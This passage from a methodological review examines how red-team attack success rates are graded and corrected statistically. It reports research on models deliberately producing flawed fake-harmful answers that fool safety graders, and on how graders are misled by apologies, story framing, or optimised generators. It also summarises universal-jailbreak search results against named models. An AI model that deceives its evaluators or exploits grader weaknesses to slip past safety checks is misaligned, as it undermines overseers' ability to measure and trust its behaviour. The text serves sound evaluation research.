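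Usefulness also takes much more expertise to judge. A worker who has passed a ten-question quiz can tell whether a model tried to help, but usually not whether its chemistry is correct. A checklist lowers the skill required, because experts make the difficult judgments once, when they write it. But the grader then looks only for the listed points, so a reply can mention them all and still give the steps in the wrong order or the wrong quantities. The labels in these audits all come from reading replies, and even an expert reader can miss an error that would be obvious to anyone who tried to follow the instructions.

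## Controlled tests of what graders respond to

Auditing a grader against human labels shows how often it is wrong, but not which feature of a reply caused the mistake. High agreement can also be misleading. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a labelled dataset in which 80% of the safe replies contain an apology. A grader that only looked for apologies would do well on it, with agreement similar to that of a grader that recognises harmful content.

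A controlled test can distinguish these graders. The tester changes one feature of a reply, leaves the harmful content alone and grades both versions. If the mark changes more often than it does when the same text is graded twice, the feature is the cause, because nothing else differs. The tester can also do the reverse, for example by keeping the wording and tone of a paper-crane guide but altering one fold so that nobody could finish the crane. A good grader should change its mark when the guide stops working, but not when only the style changes.

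### Apologies and other irrelevant features

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 language models as graders, using 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. The graders had to pick the safer reply in each pair or call a tie. The researchers then varied five features that should make no difference: an apology at the start, an invented authoritative source, a closing offer of more help, longer wording with the same meaning, and the order of the two replies.

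In their "tie detection" test, the grader compared a reply with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The score was the percentage of comparisons in which the grader chose the altered copy, minus the percentage in which it chose the original. In a more realistic test, the grader compared replies from two different models. The researchers altered all of one model's replies and measured the change in its win rate, in percentage points.

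| Grader | Apology, tie detection | Apology, shift in wins | Order, shift in wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 |

(In the last column, a positive number means that the grader favoured the reply it read first.)

GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated a reply as safer when it began with an apology, even though the rest of the text was identical. This result exaggerates the practical effect, because the grader had little else to compare. When the replies really differed, the apology shifted the results by 15 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two similarly safe models. Longer wording shifted the results by 2 points at most, despite a common belief that language models favour long answers.

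Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently less sensitive to irrelevant features, so testers have to check agreement and sensitivity separately. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried a panel of three graders, chosen partly because their biases pointed in opposite directions. It was more robust than the other panels they tried, but apologies and order still affected it.

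Most red-team graders mark one reply at a time as a success or a failure, so there is no order of replies to consider, and the other numbers do not carry over directly. The apology result is still a concern, because if a developer trained the paper-folding assistant to apologise before every answer, its attack success rate might fall even though it gave out the same guides.

### The same content in another style

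Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran a test closer to ordinary red-team grading. They took 100 labelled replies, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels, and matched them in 99–100% of cases. Four trained safety classifiers graded every version. The story style made the most difference:

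| Grader | Harmful replies missed: original | As a story | Harmless replies flagged: original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Given these error rates, the HarmBench classifier would have reported a success rate of 55% for the original replies and 39% for the stories, when the true rate was 50% for both. A generator that disguises its requests as fiction tends to get fiction back, so this grader would underestimate the success rate of such an attack.

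Some of the differences could be due to chance, because there were only 50 harmful replies. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six. Even if only those five verdicts changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's rise from six misses to 18 is much harder to attribute to chance. Rewriting a whole reply is also a less controlled change than adding an apology, because it can alter the reply's length and level of detail. A yes-or-no label would not show that a guide had become slightly vaguer.

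Eiras and colleagues also found that someone who sets out to deceive a grader can sometimes make it pass every harmful reply.

### Changing the grader's instructions

The graders in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Two experiments from 2026 used newer models as graders and varied their instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one reply from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded these replies under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing made a difference of up to 20.1 percentage points.

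Copyright requests account for much of this change. They made up a quarter of the test, and rewording moved their harmful rate by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 or less in every other category. The rate for chemical and biological requests moved by only 4.3 points, but that is large relative to their average rate of 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which wording was most accurate.

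In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders a safety policy, replaced it with a different one and counted how often the verdicts changed. The graders made some use of new facts, such as the meaning of recent slang, but when a policy drew the line between safe and unsafe differently from their training, their verdicts mostly followed the training. In the main tests the graders judged users' requests, though the researchers report consistent results for replies. A tester who adds a definition such as "count only guides that produce the figure" should therefore check whether it changes the grader's verdicts.

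### Replies that sound harmful but are useless

The experiments on style varied how replies were presented while keeping the harm constant. Other researchers have studied replies that look harmful but contain nothing harmful.

In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024), experts reviewed 200 replies. The HarmBench classifier had flagged 110 of them, and the experts judged 40 of those harmless, including some that were incoherent or factually wrong. Adding checks after the classifier, such as running any code and comparing facts with reference answers, removed 29 of the 40 false alarms and lost only two genuine successes. Half of the replies came from the team's own dataset, which it had designed to suit these checks, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The study was an audit and did not isolate what caused the false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Yan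 and colleagues, 2025) went further and found that graders rely more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge.

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instructed more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with text that looked dangerous but contained deliberate flaws, and discarded any refusals. The fakes fooled all eight graders tested, including StrongREJECT and HarmScore, which were designed to separate compliance from accuracy. Fakes from more capable models generally received higher harm scores. An early version of LlamaGuard did best, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to miss harmful replies in general.

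This experiment's weak point is its evidence that the fakes were harmless, since nobody tried to follow them. To address this, Panfilov and colleagues used school maths problems rewritten around harmful topics, which still have a correct answer. They identified cases where a model solved the harmless version but gave a wrong answer to the harmful one. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could recognise these deliberate errors in the larger models but was almost useless in the smallest. In three large models, it flagged over 99% of the fake harmful replies and under 5% of ordinary answers. This is good evidence that the models were following the instruction to deceive, but it does not prove that every fake was safe, because a recipe with one false step can still contain several true ones.

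Even without an order to fake, many models often chose to do so when given the choice of refusing, complying or faking, though GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. The prompt spelled out all three options, so the results do not show how common faking is in a normal red-team test. Where it does occur, the attack success rate penalises a system for withholding dangerous information.

If a model deliberately gives a fake answer, the attack should count as failed whether the tester defines success by the model's willingness to help or by the usefulness of its answer. But a grader who sees only the text cannot tell a deliberate error from an accidental one, and often cannot see the error at all.

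### Generators tuned on a grader's score

A grader's errors matter more when a generator learns from the grader's marks. Suppose a generator can disguise a folding request in two ways, and the grader flags every working guide. Disguise A obtains a working guide 10% of the time, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the other replies. Disguise B obtains a working guide only 2% of the time, but the other replies are enthusiastic descriptions of paper birds, 40% of which the grader wrongly flags.

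A: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.8% marked as successes

B: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.40 = 41.2% marked as successes

A generator rewarded according to the grader's scores will converge on B. The reported success rate then more than triples, while the true rate falls from 10% to 2%.

The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive. Human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety* stayed flat during optimisation, which seems to fit, but the graders' scores did not rise consistently either, so the result does not show scores rising without a rise in harm. People labelled only flagged replies, so the ratings also leave out most of the early refusals and probably hide any progress the attacks made in getting past them.

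One result in the same study fits the worry about tuning better. On the Llama replies, JailJudge's AUROC was lowest (0.48) for the attack that used a grader's feedback during optimisation and highest (0.64) for the version without that feedback. This is a single comparison, with one target model and one grader.

Panfilov and colleagues give a clearer example of high harm scores without real harm. They instructed Qwen3-32B to give fake answers, then ran an optimisation attack on it with 50 harmful requests. Refusals disappeared as the attack continued and the HarmBench classifier scored the replies as harmful, but the probe identified 96% of these replies as fakes. However, the attack optimised for a compliant opening phrase rather than the classifier's score, and a probe rather than people checked the replies. A direct test would tune a generator on one grader and have people label a random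 sample of all its replies at each stage.

### Tests for a grader

These experiments suggest several checks that a tester can run before trusting a grader. For a paired test of style, the paper-folding testers could take 100 of the assistant's replies, some with working guides and some without, and put an apology in front of each. People confirm that the content is unchanged, and the grader marks both versions. Let b be the number of replies that change from success to failure, c the number that change from failure to success, and N the number of pairs. Then

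flip rate = (b + c) / N

change in success rate = (c − b) / N

Suppose that adding an apology to 100 replies changes 12 marks from success to failure (b) and 2 from failure to success (c). The apology has then changed 14% of the marks and lowered the success rate by 10 points. If the apology made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Testers need both the percentage of marks changed and the change in the success rate, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the success rate. They should also grade some unchanged replies twice, because a grader can give different verdicts on the same text. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant repeated their test at a temperature of zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts.

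The same method can test whether the grader follows its instructions. If the testers tell it to count only guides for birds as successes, its grade for every working guide for a frog or a box should change from success to failure.

A grader that marks everything as a failure would pass the apology test, so testers also need control items with known answers. The harmless controls should include refusals in unusual wording, garbled text and confident guides with a wrong fold. The harmful controls should be guides that someone has followed successfully, written in several styles and sometimes preceded by an apology. The most informative controls are nearly identical pairs in which one guide works and the other doesn't, because the grader can't use tone or length to tell them apart.

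Testers cannot safely try out instructions for making weapons. They can substitute harmless tasks with checkable answers, like the rewritten maths problems, but a grader that spots errors in arithmetic may still miss errors in chemistry. Small sets of controls also leave considerable uncertainty about the false-positive rate. A grader with no false positives on 100 harmless controls could still have a true rate of 3%. If each request is attempted five times, that rate could cause up to 14% of requests to be wrongly counted as successes.

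When a generator has learned from one grader, a different grader should produce the final success rate, and testers should not use it until the generator is finished. If the final grader's rate is much lower than the training grader's, this suggests that the generator has exploited the training grader's mistakes. A small drop doesn't rule this out, because graders tend to misjudge the same replies. The final grader should therefore work differently from the training grader, for example by using a checklist for each request, and people should still check a sample of its grades.

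Passing all these tests shows only that a grader handles the features the testers thought to vary. A generator that tries thousands of disguises may find a style that none of the controls contained, so when people find new false alarms, testers should add them to the control set and run the tests again.

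## Correcting for grader error and reporting uncertainty

Testers who know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can estimate how much those mistakes have shifted the attack success rate, and sometimes correct for it. Epidemiologists have long done this for screening tests, which miss some sick people and wrongly flag some healthy ones. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the same methods to language models that grade other models. Their examples mostly come from tests of quality or accuracy, where successes are common.

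### From the true rate to the reported rate

Let a be the true success rate, i.e. the share of replies that are really harmful. A grader records a success either when it recognises a harmful reply, at its true-positive rate (TPR), or when it wrongly flags a harmless one, at its false-positive rate (FPR). On average, then,

ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give this equation for tests with one reply per base prompt. Solving it for a gives

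a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a grader with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 marks 30% of the paper-folding assistant's replies as successes. The true success rate is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25. To check this, take 1,000 replies, of which 250 are working guides. The grader correctly marks 225 of the guides as successes and wrongly marks 75 of the other 750 replies, for a total of 300, or 30%.

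False positives raise the raw rate and false negatives lower it. They cancel out when the true rate a equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 50% for this grader. The raw rate is too high when a is below that point and too low when a is above it. The point is much lower for a strict grader. With a TPR of 0.17 and an FPR of 0.01, the raw rate is too low whenever the true rate is above about 1%.

Solving for a is called inversion, or the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on disease screening. It can produce impossible answers. For the plain prompts in the draft MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, inversion gives a true rate of minus 18%, because the grader's FPR on labelled items was higher than the share of replies it flagged. Such a result is a warning that the error rates from the labelled items do not apply to the replies in the test.

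### Equal accuracy, different success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues use the equation to show how a grader can make two equally safe systems look different. Attacks on both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. The error rates in the table follow from these figures.

| | System A | System B |
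|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The grader flags a larger share of System B's replies than of System A's, among both harmful and harmless ones. If testers measure the error rates separately for each system, inversion returns 50% for both. If they pool their labels and use the average rates (0.83 for harmful replies and 0.23 for harmless ones), it returns 38% for A and 62% for B. Pooling widens the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

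Grader error rates differ between real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two graders often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to get past safeguards, compares its automated grading with human labels for 600 replies. The false-positive rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3.0% for every other model. The grading missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cybersecurity.

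### Why strong safeguards make grading harder

When harmful replies are rare, even a good grader will record more false successes than real ones because it grades so many harmless replies. The next table uses a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05.

| True success rate | Expected ASR | Share of recorded successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
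| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

If a developer cuts the true rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate barely changes. Testers using this grader would need roughly 14,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, compared with about 1,000 with a perfect grader.

Repeated attempts make the problem much worse because each one gives the grader another chance to flag a harmless reply. If all 100 replies to a base prompt are harmless and the grader has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

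Independent grader errors are the worst case here. If the grader makes the same mistake on every reply to one prompt and no mistakes on the others, only that prompt is wrongly counted as broken. Real graders fall somewhere between these two cases, and testers can find out where by regrading many replies to the same few prompts.

Testers can still use inversion to correct a best-of-100 rate, but they need the grader's error rates for whole prompts instead of single replies. In this example, the FPR for a prompt is 63%. If the grader catches 90% of harmful replies, its TPR for a prompt with one harmful reply and 99 harmless ones is about 96%. The grader is therefore much weaker at classifying prompts than single replies, because the gap between its TPR and FPR falls from 0.89 for single replies to about 0.33 for prompts.

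To keep false successes below 5% of prompts, the grader would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000. To be 95% confident that it meets this rate, testers would have to run it on roughly 5,800 replies labelled harmless and see no false positives. Having people read the flagged replies usually takes less work.

### Correcting with precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al.) multiplies the ASR by the grader's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This correction moved the Best-of-N attack from first place to last. It is easy to use because people only have to label flagged replies.

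In the example with an ASR of 30%, 225 of the 300 recorded successes are real, so precision is 75% and the corrected rate is 22.5%. The true rate is 25%. Precision cannot account for the 25 working guides that the grader missed, and in general

ASR × precision = TPR × a

The corrected rate is therefore too low unless the grader catches every harmful reply, and the size of the error depends on the grader. *JailMeter* (2026) compared several graders on the same dataset and found that StrongREJECT caught only 25.71% of successful attacks, so its precision-corrected rate would be about a quarter of the true one. The grader from JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, caught 98.63% with a precision of 29.09%. Its raw success rate would be far too high, but multiplying by precision would bring it close to the true rate.

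Precision also changes with the true rate, so testers cannot reuse a precision figure from one test in another. If they use the same grader on a better-protected assistant with a true rate of 1%, the measured ASR will be about 10.8% and precision about 8%. Multiplying that ASR by the old precision of 75% would give 8.1%, about eight times the true rate.

Best-of-K rates are also harder to correct, because the grader's precision applies to single replies, while the ASR counts base prompts, each of which may have several flagged replies.

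### Correcting with inversion

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend inversion and supply a confidence interval for it. The TPR and FPR come from a limited number of human labels, so they are uncertain too. If n is the number of replies in the test, and people label m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless replies, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

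[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + (1 − a)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

The terms in the numerator come from the test, the harmless labels and the harmful labels. In the folding example, with 1,000 graded replies and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 25% runs from about 18% to 32%. If the testers wrongly treated the grader's error rates as exact, they would report about 21% to 29%.

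About two thirds of the numerator comes from the harmless labels, so it would help to label more harmless replies and fewer harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, which looks optimistic. The raw rate equals the grader's false positive rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval, which would be negative, is cut off. Even with only the upper half left, their formula gives a width of about 13 points when the 200 labels are split equally.

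Inversion assumes that the grader has the same TPR and FPR on the labelled replies as in the test, but harmful replies don't have to be equally common in both. This is useful for red-teaming because testers can collect harmful examples deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up. The examples still have to resemble the harmful replies in the test, because a grader that recognises a plainly worded folding guide may miss one written as a story.

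### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach is to measure the grader's average error and subtract it. Testers grade all the replies automatically, and people label a random sample of them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) then estimates the true rate as

a = ASR − (share flagged in the sample − share harmful in the sample)

Suppose the grader marks 30% of the folding replies as successes. In a random sample of 200, it flags 62 (31%), while human reviewers find that 52 (26%) are working guides. The grader overstates the rate by 5 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 5% = 25%. This method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

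A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ that controls how much the automated grades count:

a = share harmful in the sample + λ × (ASR − share flagged in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate based only on the human labels. The testers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless grader does little to worsen it.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than inversion in large samples unless the grader is perfect. The paper also tests the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies, using about 10% of the human labels for calibration. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide on average. Those from inversion were 76 to 96 points wide, which is of little use because they cover most of the range from 0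 to 100%.

Their variance formulas also show how much precision automated grades add to a red-team test. The next table gives approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for a test with 200 randomly chosen replies labeled by humans and 1,000 others marked only by the grader. The grader's TPR is 0.90 throughout, and its FPR is 0.10 in the middle column and 0.05 in the last.

| Method | True rate 25% | True rate 1% |
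|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.0 | ±1.4 |
| Inversion | ±6.3 | ±4.0 |
| PPI | ±5.2 | ±3.4 |
| PPI++ | ±4.3 | ±1.3 |

At a true rate of 25%, PPI++ gives a noticeably more precise estimate from the same human labels. At 1%, the automated grades add almost nothing, and inversion and ordinary PPI do worse than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about inversion. By their formula, a grader that is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless replies must be about 85% accurate to improve on human labels alone when the true rate is 50%, and over 99% accurate when it is 1%.

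For a well-protected system, testers can use the grader to decide which replies people should read. Chen and colleagues outline an extension that weights each labelled reply by the inverse of its chance of selection, so people could label flagged replies at a higher rate than the rest. Suppose the grader flags 585 of 10,000 replies, and people read all 585 plus a random 200 of the other 9,415. If none of the 200 is harmful, up to 1.5% of the unflagged replies, or about 140, could still be harmful at 95% confidence. If the true rate of harmful replies were 1%, the flagged replies would contain only about 90 harmful ones. Most of the remaining uncertainty is therefore about harmful replies the grader missed.

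### When the grader's errors differ between systems

Lee and colleagues prefer inversion because PPI fails when testers reuse old labels and the true rate has changed. In the folding example, the grader overstates a true rate of 25% by 5 points. For an assistant with a true rate of 1%, the same grader would report 10.8%, which is 9.8 points too high. PPI with the old labels would subtract only 5 points and give 5.8%, whereas inversion gives exactly 1%.

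This advantage disappears if the grader's TPR and FPR also change, as they do between real systems and attacks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that comparisons can then be badly wrong. It measures a grader's quality by the difference TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. Because inversion divides by J, it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. A mismatch that shifts the numerator by 4 points shifts the result by 5 points when J is 0.8, but by 40 points when J is 0.1.

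Fiedler tested this with exam questions that have known answers. Two language models graded the biology answers of two others, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
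|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw grades put the wrong model ahead, and inversion with shared error rates made the error larger. Both methods gave 95% intervals that excluded zero, so neither result would have looked doubtful. Inversion with separate error rates avoided this false certainty, but its intervals were about 100 points wide. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, though it exaggerated the lead.

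In mathematics, the two models were practically equal, and J did not differ significantly between them. Inversion with shared error rates still gave Qwen a clear lead, 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other. PPI++ correctly found no significant difference. These are only two subjects, and marking exam answers differs from judging harm, but red-teaming does not make a grader's errors any more likely to be the same for every system.

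Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. He treats a large difference as a reason not to share error rates between models, but warns that a small difference does not justify sharing them. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.60 for both systems even though the grader's TPR and FPR differ between them. Testers should therefore compare the TPR and the FPR separately.

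| Method | What it assumes | Effect of errors that differ by system or attack |
|---|---|---|
| Precision correction | The grader misses nothing, and its precision is the same in the labelled sample and the test | With new labels for each case, it still understates the rate most where the grader misses most |
| Inversion | The TPR and FPR are the same in the labelled sample and the test | Shared error rates can create or widen a false gap, especially with a weak grader |
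| PPI and PPI++ | People label a random sample of the replies in the test | New labels for each case absorb the difference, but old labels lead to the wrong correction |

For most red-team comparisons, PPI++ with a new random sample for every combination of system and attack seems the safest choice. It is also expensive, since testing three systems against five attacks with 200 labels per combination would need 3,000 human labels. A tester who cannot afford this could compare fewer attacks, or publish the raw rates and say that grader error may explain the differences.

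Fiedler also wants evaluators to report which correction they used, whether the models shared calibration labels, and which sources of random variation the interval includes. When the diagnostics look bad, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.

### Clustering by prompt and repeated runs

Grader error is only one source of uncertainty. The folding test produced 60 successes in 500 attempts, or 12%. If all 500 attempts were independent, the 95% margin would be about ±2.8 points. But the test made five attempts at each of 100 figures, and all 60 successes came from 24 of them. An assistant that has given out a crane guide once is likely to do so again, so the next four attempts at a crane provide less information than four attempts at new figures.

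The simplest remedy is to calculate a success rate for each figure and then work out the margin of error from those 100 rates. The margin is between ±4.3 and ±5.6 points, depending on how the 60 successes are spread over the 24 figures. Testers can also use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, but they have to draw whole figures with all five attempts. When they compare two systems on the same figures, they should keep each figure's results for both systems together.

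Whether the margin of error should account for the choice of figures depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar items. For the folding assistant, these would be the success rates on the 100 figures in the test and on origami figures in general.

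If the successes are spread as evenly as possible over the 24 figures, and the five disguises are random draws from the generator, the margin is about ±2.4 points for the 100 figures and ±4.3 points for figures in general. More attempts per figure would shrink the smaller margin towards zero but would reduce the larger one much less, because it mostly reflects which figures were chosen. According to NIST's *New Report*, which announced AI 800-3, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

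Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. In a simple version for red-teaming, the probability p that an attempt succeeds would follow

log(p / (1 − p)) = effect of the system + effect of the base prompt

The left-hand side is the log-odds of p, which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. The model treats the base prompts' effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they vary. Testers could add similar terms for the attack method and each generator run.

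Keller and colleagues applied such models to results from 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. A bell curve may fit red-team data badly if most prompts never succeed and a few nearly always do, so testers should check the fit before relying on these intervals.

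The statistical models also separate variation between items from inconsistency on the same item. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading simple tables and the other on judging logical arguments. Results for a given question were more consistent in the table task, while results varied less from question to question in the logic task. In a red-team test, separating these two kinds of variation would help distinguish a consistent assistant from an erratic one.

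Mixed models describe the variation in the recorded marks but do not remove grader error. If the grader flags 5% of harmless replies, the mixed model will precisely estimate an inflated rate. Testers also need to correct for the grader's errors.

The margin should also reflect differences between runs of the generator. The five hypothetical runs with different seeds averaged 25%, with a 95% margin of about ±13 points. The margin is this wide because there are only five runs, and adding more attempts within a single run would not reduce it.

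### When no attack succeeds

When none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is the value of a for which the chance of that result, (1 − a)ⁿ, is 5%:

a = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1%, so a report should give the result as "0 of 300, upper limit 1%" instead of "0%".

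The limit is higher if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are five tries at each of 60 figures, and the assistant always responds the same way to a given figure. The test then contains only 60 independent results, and the limit is 4.9%. Successes that the grader misses also raise the limit. With a TPR of 0.67, a limit of 1% on the recorded success rate becomes about 1.5% on the true rate.

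Missed successes are a problem when testers count only attacks that pass a threshold. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. If their grading missed 33% of real successes in biology regardless of the attack, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average and usually fail to qualify. They found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, so the grading presumably misses fewer successes when the attack is strong. They argue that grading errors do not change the comparison between models. That is plausible for the large differences in their overall results, but less certain for a count of zero universal jailbreaks in biology alone.

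The limit applies only to attempts chosen in the same way as those in the test. Timm and colleagues built attacks by combining 67 known techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 at random, and none was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper limit is then about 0.3%, which still allows for 300,000 universal attacks among 100 million combinations. This is also why they report a minimum cost for these models. Someone who picks combinations at random would need at least 330 tries on average to find one that works, but the test gives no maximum.

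An attacker has no reason to pick at random. Timm and colleagues also had an experienced red-teamer choose 500 combinations of the same techniques.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

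For Grok, the random search gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 8%. This is a sound estimate of how often a random combination works, but the expert's success rate was about ten times the interval's upper end. The expert found no working combinations for Claude or GPT, which is stronger evidence than the random search alone, but it covers only one person's choices, which were not adapted to either model. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that query a system repeatedly and adjust to its replies. An attacker who does this changes the probability of success from one attempt to the next, so no number of failed random attempts puts an upper bound on what that attacker could achieve.

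## Tests of deployed safeguards and trials with people

Even a perfectly graded attack success rate (ASR) only describes replies in a test. Developers value a low ASR because they expect it to go with less misuse, which is a claim about criterion validity. Checking this directly would require comparing ASRs with confirmed misuse across several systems. No public study appears to have done this, and the results would be hard to interpret. Suppose the developer of the paper-folding assistant cuts its ASR from 24% to 5%, and the number of accounts it catches collecting folding guides falls from 40 a month to 10. The attackers may have given up, moved to a rival's assistant, or found disguises that get past both the filter and the monitoring.

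The available evidence is about the steps between a test and real harm. Some studies measure how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards of deployed systems, and others measure how much AI systems help their users.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) draws on two years of testing. The institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. These attacks drew answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. All the systems would fail a test of whether an attack can succeed, but the time an expert needed to find the attack varied greatly.

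| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two providers (biological misuse) | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Two subjects on the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open and closed model weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

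In the first comparison, the attack on the older model succeeded on 98% of requests and the attack on the newer one on 89%. The attack on the older model used a publicly known weakness, while a specialist had to develop a new attack for the newer one, and the AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. For a developer worried about novices, this difference in effort is much more informative than the small drop in success rate.

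These pairs illustrate how uneven safeguards are, and the Institute says it does not aim to compare particular developers. It also cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure does not account for whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. The Institute compared models' scores on the science benchmark GPQA with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

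Expert hours may also be a poor measure of a safeguard's strength once software can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool is constrained by queries, money and the risk of losing an account. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence about how long today's safeguards would hold.

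### Few testers, with different skills

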